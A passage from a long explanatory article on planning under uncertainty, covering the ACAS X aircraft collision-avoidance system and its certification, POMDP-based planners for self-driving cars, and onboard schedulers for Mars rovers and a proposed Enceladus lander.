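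This behaviour depends entirely on the pilot model. Some real pilots react in less than five seconds, and for them a late alert could prevent a collision. When Kochenderfer and colleagues allowed for immediate responses, the policy issued alerts closer to the collision. It can still issue no alert when neither a climb nor a descent would be enough to avoid the collision.

The policy also delays an alert when the intruder is at nearly the same height and there is still time. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it follows from the costs. Suppose random movements are equally likely to take the intruder above or below. If the system issues a climb advisory at once, there is an even chance that it will have to reverse the advisory, so the average cost is 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.006. If it waits a few seconds until the direction is clear, the cost is only 0.001, or zero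 if the aircraft have moved safely apart. Waiting is therefore better unless it raises the probability of a conflict by more than about 0.005. TCAS has no such delay, and earlier methods that alerted as soon as the probability of conflict passed a threshold could not have produced one, because they did not account for what the system might do later.

### Simulations and flight tests

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared their prototype with TCAS on the same million encounters:

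| | TCAS | MDP prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 101 | 2 |
| Alerts | 994,640 | 540,113 |
| Strengthenings | 45,969 | 39,549 |
| Reversals | 193,582 | 1,242 |

The comparison favours the prototype because the simulated aircraft moved with the same random accelerations that the prototype had been optimised for. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos themselves called for tests with more realistic encounters.

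Real near-collisions are too rare to supply enough encounters, so engineers use encounter models, which generate artificial ones with the statistics of real traffic. The models for ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One network of probabilities draws the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, and a second draws how they change from moment to moment. The networks have to capture how the variables depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.

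The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives the international targets as 0.18 against an intruder without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against an intruder with one. TCAS is estimated to reduce the risk by factors of 8 and 62, which correspond to ratios of about 0.13 and 0.02. If these estimates are right, TCAS already met the targets, so the case for replacing it depended heavily on reducing unnecessary alerts and adapting to new kinds of aircraft.

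In the 2012 tests, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.0480, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it issued more alerts than TCAS, 10,363 against 7,580. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced this to the MDP, which did not model such approaches. It assumed that aircraft wander at random, so it treated two aircraft lined up with neighbouring runways as dangerous. A variant, ACAS Xo, now handles such operations.

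More recent figures show a smaller safety gain. The Air Current reports a 20% lower risk of collision than with TCAS and 65% fewer nuisance alerts. The designers may have given up some safety for fewer alerts, although different test encounters could also explain the change.

The tuning took 15 months. The team repeatedly simulated the system, examined the results and changed the logic by hand or with an automated search. Each round took a lot of computation, so they also used surrogate models, which are fast approximations, to predict how changing the MDP's penalties would affect the results. The FAA, its European counterparts, manufacturers and pilots' associations all had views on how many alerts were acceptable. The engineers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes for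 the most likely paths to a near-collision and reported them to the developers.

Simulations depend on assumptions about sensors and pilots, so flight tests followed. In two major campaigns, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which provided data to correct the simulators and exposed several faults in the system. The encounters had to stay safe, which limited how closely they could resemble a real emergency. Airline pilots and other regular crews then flew with ACAS Xa, the version for large aeroplanes, across the United States for nine months. This evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisories and the software that tracks other aircraft.

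### Approved but not yet in service

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote the technical standard for ACAS Xa with regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. RTCA publishes it as DO-385A. Using a table made the standard easier to implement because manufacturers no longer have to translate many rules into software. They program the lookup and load the approved table, which they can later replace without changing the code. The FAA issued its corresponding equipment approval document, TSO-C219, in 2020. Since February 2025, EU rules (European Union, 2025) have allowed large turbine aeroplanes to carry either the latest TCAS or ACAS Xa.

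By mid-2026, no airline was using ACAS X in regular service. According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), the US requirement applies only to completely new aircraft types, and ACSS seems to be the only major avionics company working on ACAS X equipment. ACSS product manager Cam Morast expects ACAS Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervenes. Versions for other aircraft will probably come first. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu, for drones, in 2027 and ACAS Xr, for helicopters, around 2029.

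The collision of an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people, has put pressure on Congress to act. TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact, but no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses resolution advisories near the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, repeated the encounter in simulation. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. It would not have given an instruction either, because its designers kept the TCAS altitude limits so that crews would find the two systems alike. Lowering the limit to 300 feet above the ground reduced the simulated risk of a near mid-air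 collision by more than 90%, so in this case the rule inherited from TCAS restricted the system more than the MDP did.

The NTSB (2026) has asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit wherever TCAS is compulsory, and to study lower altitude limits. In spring 2026 the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). The bill would make the FAA require an upgrade from TCAS to ACAS Xa, according to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The Senate's rival bill, the ROTOR Act, called only for a plan for ACAS X and focused on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November, negotiators from both chambers agreed on requirements for ADS-B In but were still discussing the military provisions (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

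### Why collision avoidance suits an MDP

Few vehicle planning problems are as small as aircraft collision avoidance. Most encounters involve only two aircraft. The planner looks less than a minute ahead, so the computation needs only a few dozen backward steps and no discount factor. The actions are few because pilots under stress need simple instructions. Radar records supply thousands of realistic encounters for testing, and the main penalties are for a handful of events that pilots and regulators can discuss.

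The vertical problem needs only five variables because it excludes horizontal manoeuvres. ACAS Xu also advises turns, because many drones cannot climb fast enough. Its horizontal table has seven variables: distance, bearing, relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are close in height. Engineers have compressed such tables with neural networks, but a network then needs its own proof of safety.

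In 2022, Katz and colleagues used the same seven variables for a system that tells an air taxi to speed up or slow down, so that it can stay on its planned path. The speed changes had to be gentle enough for passengers, so the grid needed many levels of speed to capture their effect. It has almost 16 billion states, even with τ in steps of 10 seconds instead of one. On its own, the system had risk ratios 6 to 69 times those of the vertical and horizontal versions, partly because slowing down only delays a collision between two aircraft flying straight at each other.

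## How do self-driving cars use these models?

ACAS X can treat another aircraft's movements as random drift because encounters are brief and the sky is mostly empty. A car, however, passes within metres of people whose next move depends on where they are going. Its sensors measure positions and speeds fairly well, but they can't measure intentions or detect what is behind a parked lorry. Researchers therefore often model driving as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is other road users' intentions and whatever is behind obstructions.

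### From belief to action at a left turn

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across an oncoming lane, in a country that drives on the right. One car is approaching. Its driver will either go straight on or turn into a car park just before the junction, and 30% of drivers here use the car park. The approaching car starts to slow down. Drivers heading for the car park slow down at this point 90% of the time, and drivers going straight on do so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this driver will turn off is now

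0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66.

The penalty is 1 point for each second of waiting and 1,000 points for a collision. If the self-driving car turns in front of a driver who is going straight on, that driver usually brakes in time, but 5% of such turns end in a collision, so the average penalty is 50. The probability that the driver is going straight on is 0.34, so the average penalty for turning now is 0.34 × 50 = 17. Letting the other car go by takes 5 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 5.

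The car can also watch for one more second before deciding. By then, 90% of the drivers who are turning off have visibly begun to steer, and the sensors wrongly report steering for 1% of those who are not. If the car sees steering, which has a probability of 0.60, the probability that the driver is going straight on falls to 0.6%, and the expected cost of turning is only 0.29. If it sees none, it waits another 4 seconds. The expected cost of this plan is 1 + 0.60 × 0.29 + 0.40 × 4 ≈ 2.8, so the car should watch for another second.

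A planner that acted on the most likely intention would have turned at once. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) warn of a similar danger in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*. Their car estimates a probability of 0.51 that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it accelerates to pass him. When he starts to turn towards the road, the probability drops to 0.35, but the car is now going too fast to stop.

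QMDP would make the correct decision in the left-turn example. It assumes that the car will know the driver's intention after one second, so it values waiting at 1 + 0.34 × 4 ≈ 2.4. That is slightly too optimistic, but the car does learn most of what it needs just by waiting.

If a parked lorry hides the oncoming lane, the car gains no information by waiting. Human drivers edge forward until they can see. A full POMDP planner can find this manoeuvre on its own, because edging forward leads to better-informed beliefs. QMDP values waiting as highly as edging forward, as it did with the rover's useless pause, so the car may never move.

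The planner also needs to represent road users that the car's sensors can't detect. One method adds "phantom" road users to the hidden areas, with probabilities based on the map, so that one is more likely near a bus stop than beside a wall. If these probabilities are zero, the planner treats every hidden stretch of road as empty, and if they are too high, the car stops whenever a parked van blocks its view.

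*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) deals with a vehicle that blocks the view of a crossing. A conventional controller follows the path, and a POMDP determines how much the car should slow down in case a pedestrian is about to cross. The paper solves the POMDP with QMDP, whose weakness matters less here than at the junction because a car that keeps moving will see more of the crossing anyway.

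### Early systems on real vehicles

In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that a person has one of a few intentions. They modeled how people move under each intention and combined these models into a POMDP in which only the intention is hidden. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the planner computed its policy offline for a fixed environment. It chose an action for each pedestrian separately, then carried out the most conservative of these actions.

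Bai and colleagues planned online instead, and drove a golf cart through a busy plaza at the National University of Singapore. A conventional search picks the route through the crowd and sets the steering. The POMDP controls only whether the cart speeds up, holds its speed or slows down. The route search considers 37 changes of heading at each step, so planning steering and speed together would have meant comparing 111 actions instead of 3.

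A pedestrian's intention is a destination, such as a shop entrance or the bus stop, and there is one extra "destination" for standing still. The model assumes that people walk towards their destination with some random error in direction. After each movement, the planner updates its belief about every destination g:

b′(g) ∝ P(new position | old position, speed, g) × b(g).

When a pedestrian steps towards the bus stop, the planner raises the probability that they are going there. It also keeps the probability of every possible destination above zero, so that it can correct its estimate if the pedestrian changes their mind.

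The planner tracks the six nearest people. Even with positions rounded to half a metre, about 10³¹ observations are possible at each step, too many to list, so DESPOT examines only those that occur in its sampled scenarios. On a four-core computer, it could look up to 90 steps ahead and still choose an action three times a second. The cart never went faster than 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and its emergency brake engaged if anyone came within half a metre.

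In one test, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" soon became his most likely intention, but the cart kept braking because there was a fair chance that he would walk on, and hitting him would be far worse than a short delay. The cart accelerated past him only once it was nearly certain that he intended to stand still.

Nobody can repeat a real crowd exactly, so Bai and colleagues compared planners in simulation, using recorded pedestrians. In more than 10,000 runs, the POMDP planner had a near miss in 0.43% of cases and took 39 seconds on average, compared with 1.92% and 48 seconds for a simple controller that reacted to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this controller was a weak baseline. The recorded pedestrians also did not react to the cart, whereas real ones might step aside.

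A car at a junction may have to deal with more road users than a single POMDP can handle. Five vehicles with 100 possible states each have 10 billion joint states. *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2017) presents a model called MODIA, which avoids the joint problem and which Nissan used on test cars. Engineers define a set of small decision problems in advance, such as how to deal with one other vehicle at a junction. On the road, the car starts a copy of the relevant problem for each road user it meets and combines the results. At a junction, each copy produces one of three actions, stop, edge forward or go, and the car takes the most cautious one.

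With this design, doubling the number of road users only roughly doubles the computation. ACAS X handles several intruders in a similar way. But no copy takes the others into account, so the car can't find a plan that depends on how two other vehicles will affect each other. In a dense crowd, at least one copy may be recommending a stop at any moment.

### Vec-QMDP and HyPlan

Jin, Dong and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, apply POMDP planning to full city traffic in *Vec-QMDP* (2026). A neural network first predicts several possible trajectories for each road user, along with their probabilities. The planner then draws 64 scenarios from these predictions, and in each scenario every road user follows one trajectory.

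The car chooses from nine actions, each combining one of three paths (such as keeping its lane or changing to the next one) with one of three sideways shifts (a metre left, none, or a metre right). Each action lasts 2 seconds and the planner looks 8 seconds ahead, so it makes four decisions in a row, giving 9⁴ = 6,561 possible sequences in each scenario. A standard car-following formula sets the speed.

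The value of an action a is its average over the K = 64 scenarios:

Q(b, a) ≈ (1/K) Σ [ R(s, a) + γVₖ(s′ₖ) ],

where s′ₖ is the state that follows in scenario k and Vₖ is the best value from there if the planner knows that scenario k is the true one. This is QMDP with sampled futures. Once the car has taken its first action, the scenarios no longer affect one another, so the computer can search them all at the same time. Eight processor threads each handle eight scenarios, applying every instruction to all eight at once.

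The planner then turns the chosen actions into a smooth trajectory. It generates one candidate per scenario, tests each against the other scenarios in its group of eight and keeps the one with the best average. If a driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting in, 64 ordinary scenarios will miss it 94% of the time, so for this step the planner samples dangerous behaviour more often than predicted and gives those samples correspondingly less weight. The search that chooses the actions still relies on ordinary scenarios.

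Jin and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated 15-second drives based on recorded traffic. Its score combines safety, progress and obedience to traffic rules. The table gives results for 272 difficult scenes, first with other road users that react to the car and then with ones that simply repeat the recording:

| Planner | Score, reactive traffic | Score, recorded traffic | Planning time |
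|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.3 | 80 ms |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 82.0 | 78.9 | over 80 ms |
| Hi-Drive (POMDP, serial) | 83.1 | 81.2 | 503 ms |
| HyP-DESPOT (POMDP, parallel) | 82.8 | 81.8 | 259 ms |
| Vec-QMDP | 84.2 | 82.8 | 14 ms |

Vec-QMDP builds its search tree about 155 times faster than HyP-DESPOT, but its score is only 1.0 to 1.4 points higher. Its results stop improving after about 14 milliseconds, even when it has 100. Computing time therefore no longer seems to limit this planner. The remaining errors probably come from the predictions, the short list of actions or the QMDP assumption.

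A decision takes 65 milliseconds, including the prediction network, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 90 centimetres. Jin and colleagues measured this on a server processor, and they cite earlier results suggesting that a car's computer would be about 2.2 times slower. During its search, the planner also assumes that other road users keep to their predicted trajectories whatever the car does, so it can't plan a manoeuvre that relies on another driver making room.

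Because it uses QMDP, the planner also assigns no value to actions such as edging forward to get a better view. Jin and colleagues concede this and suggest adding a reward for reducing uncertainty. On a standard problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, the modified planner scored 16.8, compared with 13.4 for DESPOT, and was 157 times faster. But engineers then have to choose the size of that reward, whereas solving a full POMDP derives the value of information from the other rewards.

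*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) keeps the full belief tree but uses a neural network to avoid searching most of it. A conventional search chooses the path, as on the golf cart, and a variant of DESPOT chooses whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. Reinforcement learning trains the network to estimate the value of a belief. While the car is driving, the planner runs the network ten times for each belief, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. If the ten estimates agree closely, the planner uses the network's estimate and stops searching that branch. HyPlan's trees contain 16 beliefs on average, compared with 543 for the same kind of search without a network.

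The test consisted of about 23,000 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. The scenes are modelled on the most critical situations in a German study of real accidents.

| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to destination | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP search alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Learned policy alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
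| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

These scenes are designed to be dangerous, so their crash rates can't be used to estimate those of ordinary driving. HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses of the seven methods compared, but it took the longest to reach its destination, 57% longer than the learned policy. Some of its advantage may come from driving more cautiously. The search without a network crashed more often than the learned policy, even though it took nearly eight times as long to make each decision.

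The network's confidence estimates tended to be too high, so Pfaffmann and colleagues used a separate set of scenes to correct them. Without this correction, the planner stopped searching too early and was the fastest but least safe version they tried.

### Policies trained in simulation

Both of these planners search while the car is driving. Reinforcement learning instead uses the MDP to train a neural network beforehand. Engineers reward progress and penalise collisions in simulated traffic, and the car runs only the finished network. At the left turn, this network might output "wait", but it would not compute the costs of 17, 5 and 2.8. Engineers would not have specified how often a slowing driver turns off, and whatever the network has learned about such drivers is spread across its weights.

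Many driving networks start by imitating human drivers. *SimWAM* (2026) points out that imitation limits them to behaviour people have demonstrated and only indirectly reflects how well they drive overall. A small error can also put the car in a position that no human driver in the data was ever in, so it has no example to follow. With reinforcement learning, the network learns from the results of its own mistakes.

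Developers often combine the two. In *CLEAR* (2026), a pretrained model plans a path and a speed, and reinforcement learning trains a second policy only to correct them. *PerlAD* (2026) uses imitation for the path and reinforcement learning for the speed, much as the POMDP controlled only the golf cart's speed. It trains in a simulation built from recorded data, which saves computation by representing traffic as geometric shapes instead of generating camera images. Its driving score on Bench2Drive, another simulated benchmark, was 10.29% higher than the previous reinforcement learning method of this kind.

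A policy that drives from camera images usually needs a simulator that can generate such images. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a learned world model that generates views from several cameras and changes them in response to the car's actions. In a published method that it cites, the world model stays fixed while the policy learns, with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying in the centre of the lane. The developers have run their own training process from start to finish, and their road testers noticed better driving, but the paper gives no figures. A policy trained this way may learn to exploit errors in the world model, since it has no other source of experience.

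The simulator also has to control the other road users. Road users replayed from recordings don't respond to the car. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the vehicles, so each car meets traffic that reacts to it and improves along with it. AlphaZero learned chess this way. If the other copies stayed fixed, each car would face an ordinary MDP or POMDP, but they are all learning, so the transition model shifts during training. Self-play can create huge numbers of encounters without human data, but the copies may settle on habits that work only among themselves. For example, if they all learn to give way to the car that arrives faster, the policy will be dangerous among people who don't.

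### What robotaxi companies disclose

The word "planning" can refer to quite different calculations:

| Method | Prepared in advance | Computed on the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit POMDP planning | A model of traffic and a set of rewards | A search through possible futures, starting from the present belief | Bai and colleagues' golf cart |
| Learned policy | A network trained by imitation or reinforcement learning | The network's output | *CLEAR* |
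| Trajectory optimisation | A model of the car and a cost function | The cheapest path and speeds for a given forecast, without considering what the car may observe later | The path controller in the 2018 crosswalk study |

A system can combine all of these. Vec-QMDP, for example, uses a learned network to make predictions, a POMDP search to choose actions and an optimiser to produce the final trajectory.

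Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One neural network combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and radar. Another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. Waymo first trains large versions of these models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them for use in the cars. It also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving software receives rewards and penalties for its actions. This amounts to training on an MDP, although Waymo doesn't use the term.

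A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these checks are based on physical constraints and traffic laws, but the layer also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) reports that the on-board computer makes decisions within milliseconds and that its hardware is used mainly for neural networks.

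None of these three posts mentions a POMDP or names a planning algorithm, such as tree search or trajectory optimisation. They also don't explain whether the car compares several trajectories, how it chooses between them or whether it keeps a belief about hidden pedestrians. The hardware would suit a network that produces trajectories directly, but Vec-QMDP shows that a search can also finish within milliseconds. So Waymo has disclosed that it trains a policy with rewards, but not whether the car does any explicit planning on the road.

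Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By that description, these cars use learned policies and do not solve an MDP while driving. The article does not explain how the networks are trained or whether their output is checked.

Waymo and Tesla may be more alike than their public arguments suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* rejects the view that Waymo depends on handwritten rules. Waymo's researchers had already built EMMA, a model that produces trajectories directly from camera images, though they said it "faces challenges for real-world deployment" because its spatial reasoning is weak and it needs a lot of computing power.

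### Explicit planning or end-to-end learning?

Explicit planners appeal mainly because engineers can inspect them. If the car makes a bad left turn, they can look up the belief (0.66) and the penalty for a collision (1,000) and see which number was wrong. They can also raise that penalty without retraining anything. Jin and colleagues add that a fast search can detect unlikely but dangerous events, such as another car cutting in aggressively, and that their planner needs no training data of its own. But the planner depends on a trained prediction network, so the search will miss any manoeuvre to which that network assigns zero probability.

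An explicit planner also considers only what its designers put into the state. In the golf cart's model, every pedestrian either walks to a known destination or stands still, so the model can't represent a child chasing a ball. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A model that includes only positions and speeds would treat the lane as free, while a person would turn round. An end-to-end network can in principle respond to anything the cameras show, and developers can improve it with more data instead of more rules.

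Waymo accepts much of this argument. It replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, because the older design became unmaintainable as the service grew. But it still checks a network's output before the car acts on it. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the company's safety standard when so many cars are on the road. Waymo published no measurements to support this, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

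The validation layer needs the positions of other road users to predict a collision, which is one reason Waymo keeps an explicit state, in the form of a list of objects, inside its learned system. If the layer gets that list from the same perception network as the driver, neither will detect a pedestrian whom the network misses. Waymo calls the layer independent but hasn't explained how separate its perception is.

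The nuPlan results favour a mixture. On the difficult scenes with reactive traffic, a refinement step raised the learned Diffusion Planner's score from 68.8 to 82.0, within about two points of Vec-QMDP. But nuPlan gives every planner the processed positions of the other road users, so it can't test the main claim for end-to-end learning, that the original images contain information these positions leave out.

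## How do rovers and space probes use them?

Operators can send a command to a self-driving car in a fraction of a second, but a rover on another planet is too far away for that. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Mars rovers. A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. If a driver on Earth saw a rock in the rover's path, the picture would already be 12.5 minutes old, and a command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive.

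Contact with Earth is also rare. *Decision-Theoretic Control of Planetary Rovers*, by Zilberstein, Washington and colleagues, explains that cost and scarce communication links limit a Mars mission to one or two sessions a day. Between sessions, the rover has to operate on its own, with a slow, low-power processor that can withstand radiation. Planning is easier for a probe in deep space, where the environment changes little and actions have fairly predictable results.

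Engineers have traditionally dealt with a rover's uncertainty by sending it a list of timed commands that allows for the worst case. If the rover finishes an activity early, it waits until the next command is due. If it runs late, it may abandon the activity or stop all non-essential work until Earth sends a new plan. The rover of the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission spent an estimated 40% to 75% of its time doing nothing because its plans had failed, according to Bresina, Dearden and colleagues in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*.

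### The rover problem

In 2002, Bresina and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center published their paper as a challenge to AI researchers. A rover has a list of possible experiments, each with a scientific value. Its plan for the day should maximize the expected total value within limits on time, power and data storage. This problem resembles an MDP, but the MDP methods of the time could not solve it.

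One reason is that a rover does several things at once, such as warming up an instrument while it drives. In an ordinary MDP, the vehicle takes one action, arrives in a new state and chooses again. If actions overlap, the state has to record how far each one has progressed. Five overlapping actions with ten stages each have 100,000 possible combinations of stages. Semi-Markov decision processes, an extension of MDPs, allow actions of uncertain length, but Bresina and colleagues noted that these models could not represent overlapping actions with complicated timing rules.

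Most of the uncertainty also concerns continuous quantities. The energy a drive uses, for example, depends on the slope, the soil and wheel slip, and can take any value in a range. Planners of the time required a short list of outcomes for each action, like the two outcomes of crossing the sand. Dividing a continuous range into levels in advance doesn't work well, because the right size of level depends on the purpose of the drive. The rover's position has to be very precise if it is about to place an instrument on a rock, but much less precise if it only needs a photograph from a new angle.

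The third difficulty is size. A day's plan contains about a hundred actions. If each had just two possible outcomes, there would be about 10³⁰ possible histories. Operators also have to understand and simulate the plan before they send it, so even a perfect policy would be of little use if it were too large to check.

Replanning after each surprise avoids some of this work, but Bresina and colleagues doubted that a rover could rely on it alone. The onboard computer might be too slow, and mission staff have to approve risky actions in advance. Some emergencies also need preparation. For example, if a backup system takes time to warm up, the rover has to switch on the heater before it knows whether it will need the system.

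In the worked example, the rover's main plan is to approach a target, dig, back away and take spectral images worth 100 points. It can replace the spectral images with a high-resolution photograph worth 10. It can also abandon the target, take a panorama worth 5, use software to find rocks in it, and take spectral images of those rocks, worth 50. If the rover starts at 13:45, a planner that prepares for the worst case will choose the photograph, which earns 10 in every case. The main plan earns nothing in the worst case, 32 in the average case and 100 in the best.

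A plan with branches does better than either. The rover starts the main plan, checks the time and its battery after backing away, and takes the photograph if it can no longer finish the spectral images. Bresina and colleagues found the best branches by working backwards from the rewards, as in value iteration, but this was practical only because the example was tiny.

An existing method for scheduling telescopes adds branches at the points where the plan is most likely to fail. For a rover, these points can come too late. By the time failure is likely, the battery may be too low for any of the alternatives, so the plan needs to branch earlier.

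### Time and energy as part of the state

An MDP can account for a draining battery if its state includes the charge. But Zilberstein and colleagues say the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources. With 100 levels each for time, energy and data storage, the four states of the rover with two routes become four million.

Zilberstein and colleagues reduced the work by treating each experiment as a small MDP. The experiments are nearly independent, except that they share resources. Suppose the remaining rocks would earn 30 points with 10 units of energy and 26 points with 8. An extra measurement at the current rock that uses 2 units then has an opportunity cost of 4 points, and the rover should make it only if it is worth more than that. The computer prepares a policy for each experiment in advance, and the rover adjusts it by estimating the opportunity cost on the spot.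 The researchers designed this method for K9, a prototype rover on Earth.

Another approach is to leave the resource continuous. Suppose the rover with two routes has a battery that lasts a certain number of days, and can also stop for good at no further cost. If it is Stuck, the best action depends on the charge:

| Charge left when Stuck | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 days | stop | 0 |
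| At least 2 but less than 3 days | force | 0.3 |
| At least 3 but less than 4 days | gentle | 1.5 |

With 2.5 days of charge left, the gentle manoeuvre would use 2 days and leave too little to cross the sand. Using force leaves enough charge for one crossing, worth 7, so its value is −6 + 0.9 × 7 = 0.3. With 3.5 days left, the gentle manoeuvre is better again. The charge can take infinitely many values, but the planner only has to store the levels at which the best action changes.

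*A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*, by Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues, presents HAO\*, a search algorithm developed for rovers. It searches states that combine discrete variables, such as the rover's location, with continuous ones, such as its energy. HAO\* extends AO\*, an older algorithm that could not handle loops. There are no loops if a resource only ever runs down, because a rover that returns to Base has less charge than before and is therefore in a new state.

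Like the heuristic searches for ordinary MDPs, HAO\* can skip states that an optimal policy would never reach. Meuleau and colleagues reported good results on rover problems and found the algorithm especially effective when resources are scarce, since a rover with little energy can reach few states. But HAO\* assumes that resources never increase, which is true of time and rocket fuel but not of a battery that solar panels recharge. Bresina and colleagues had already warned that their own backward calculation fails in that case.

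### What missions have flown

Space agencies have flown several planners that make their own decisions, but none of the best-known ones solves an MDP. In 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested software called Remote Agent. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in their paper on APIARY, a robot experiment aboard the International Space Station, call the probe's planner a "constraint satisfaction planner". It scheduled scientific observations and the turns the probe had to make for them. This kind of planner looks for a schedule that obeys every rule, such as not pointing the camera in two directions at once. Unlike an MDP, it doesn't weigh outcomes by their probability.

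NASA's Perseverance rover carries three systems that make decisions on Mars. AutoNav finds a path around obstacles as the rover drives. AEGIS picks rocks in wide-angle images and points an instrument at them, so the rover can study them without waiting for instructions. The Onboard Planner schedules the rover's activities. Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some scientific campaigns in 25% fewer days.

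These savings come from removing the safety margins that kept earlier rovers idle. One action in Bresina and colleagues' example takes 1,000 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A cautious operator might reserve 2,000 seconds for it, and on average half of that time would be wasted. JPL (2024) says the main difficulty is predicting how long activities will take and how cold the rover will be, which matters because it has to heat some of its parts before using them. The Onboard Planner has up-to-date information on the battery, the heating and the stored data, so it can use time that operators on Earth would have had to reserve.

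The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, or when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected, according to JPL (2025). This replanning is enough when the rover loses only time or energy to a surprise. The planner also adjusts to unexpected changes in temperature and battery performance, according to *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025).

The Onboard Planner took over on October 5, 2023, according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). By December 2025 it had run Perseverance for more than 700 Martian days. In that time the rover carried out over 12,000 activities, drove more than 20 kilometres and collected more than 10 rock cores, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). No MDP planner has a comparable record in space.

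In December 2025, JPL also tried planning drives with a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Claude plotted a route of about 400 metres through a field of rocks, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It used the same images and data as human planners and produced a series of waypoints. Engineers checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulated copy of the rover before sending the commands. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10, according to Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. Claude did this work on Earth before the drives, so it replaced part of the human planners' job but gave the rover no new way to respond to surprises. It produced a route rather than the policy that would have come from solving an MDP.

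### Looking for life on Enceladus

*Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Kim, Warner and colleagues, 2025) uses a POMDP to plan experiments for the Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed NASA mission. Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, has an ocean under its surface and sprays icy material into space. The Orbilander would collect this material and use six instruments to test it for signs of life. Some of these signs, such as cell membranes, can decay within hours or days, so scientists on Earth may not have time to choose each test.

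The state consists of the sample's volume, which the spacecraft can measure, and whether the sample contains life, which it can't observe directly. At each step it can run one of the six instruments, collect more material, or end the task by declaring that the sample does or doesn't contain life. One instrument, a nanopore sequencer, uses up 89% of a full chamber, while the other five together use 13%.

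A Bayesian network gives the probability of each reading with and without life, and shows how the readings depend on one another. The acidity of the sample, for instance, depends on its amino acids, which depend on whether it contains life. The researchers based the probabilities on the scientific literature because there are hardly any measurements from icy moons.

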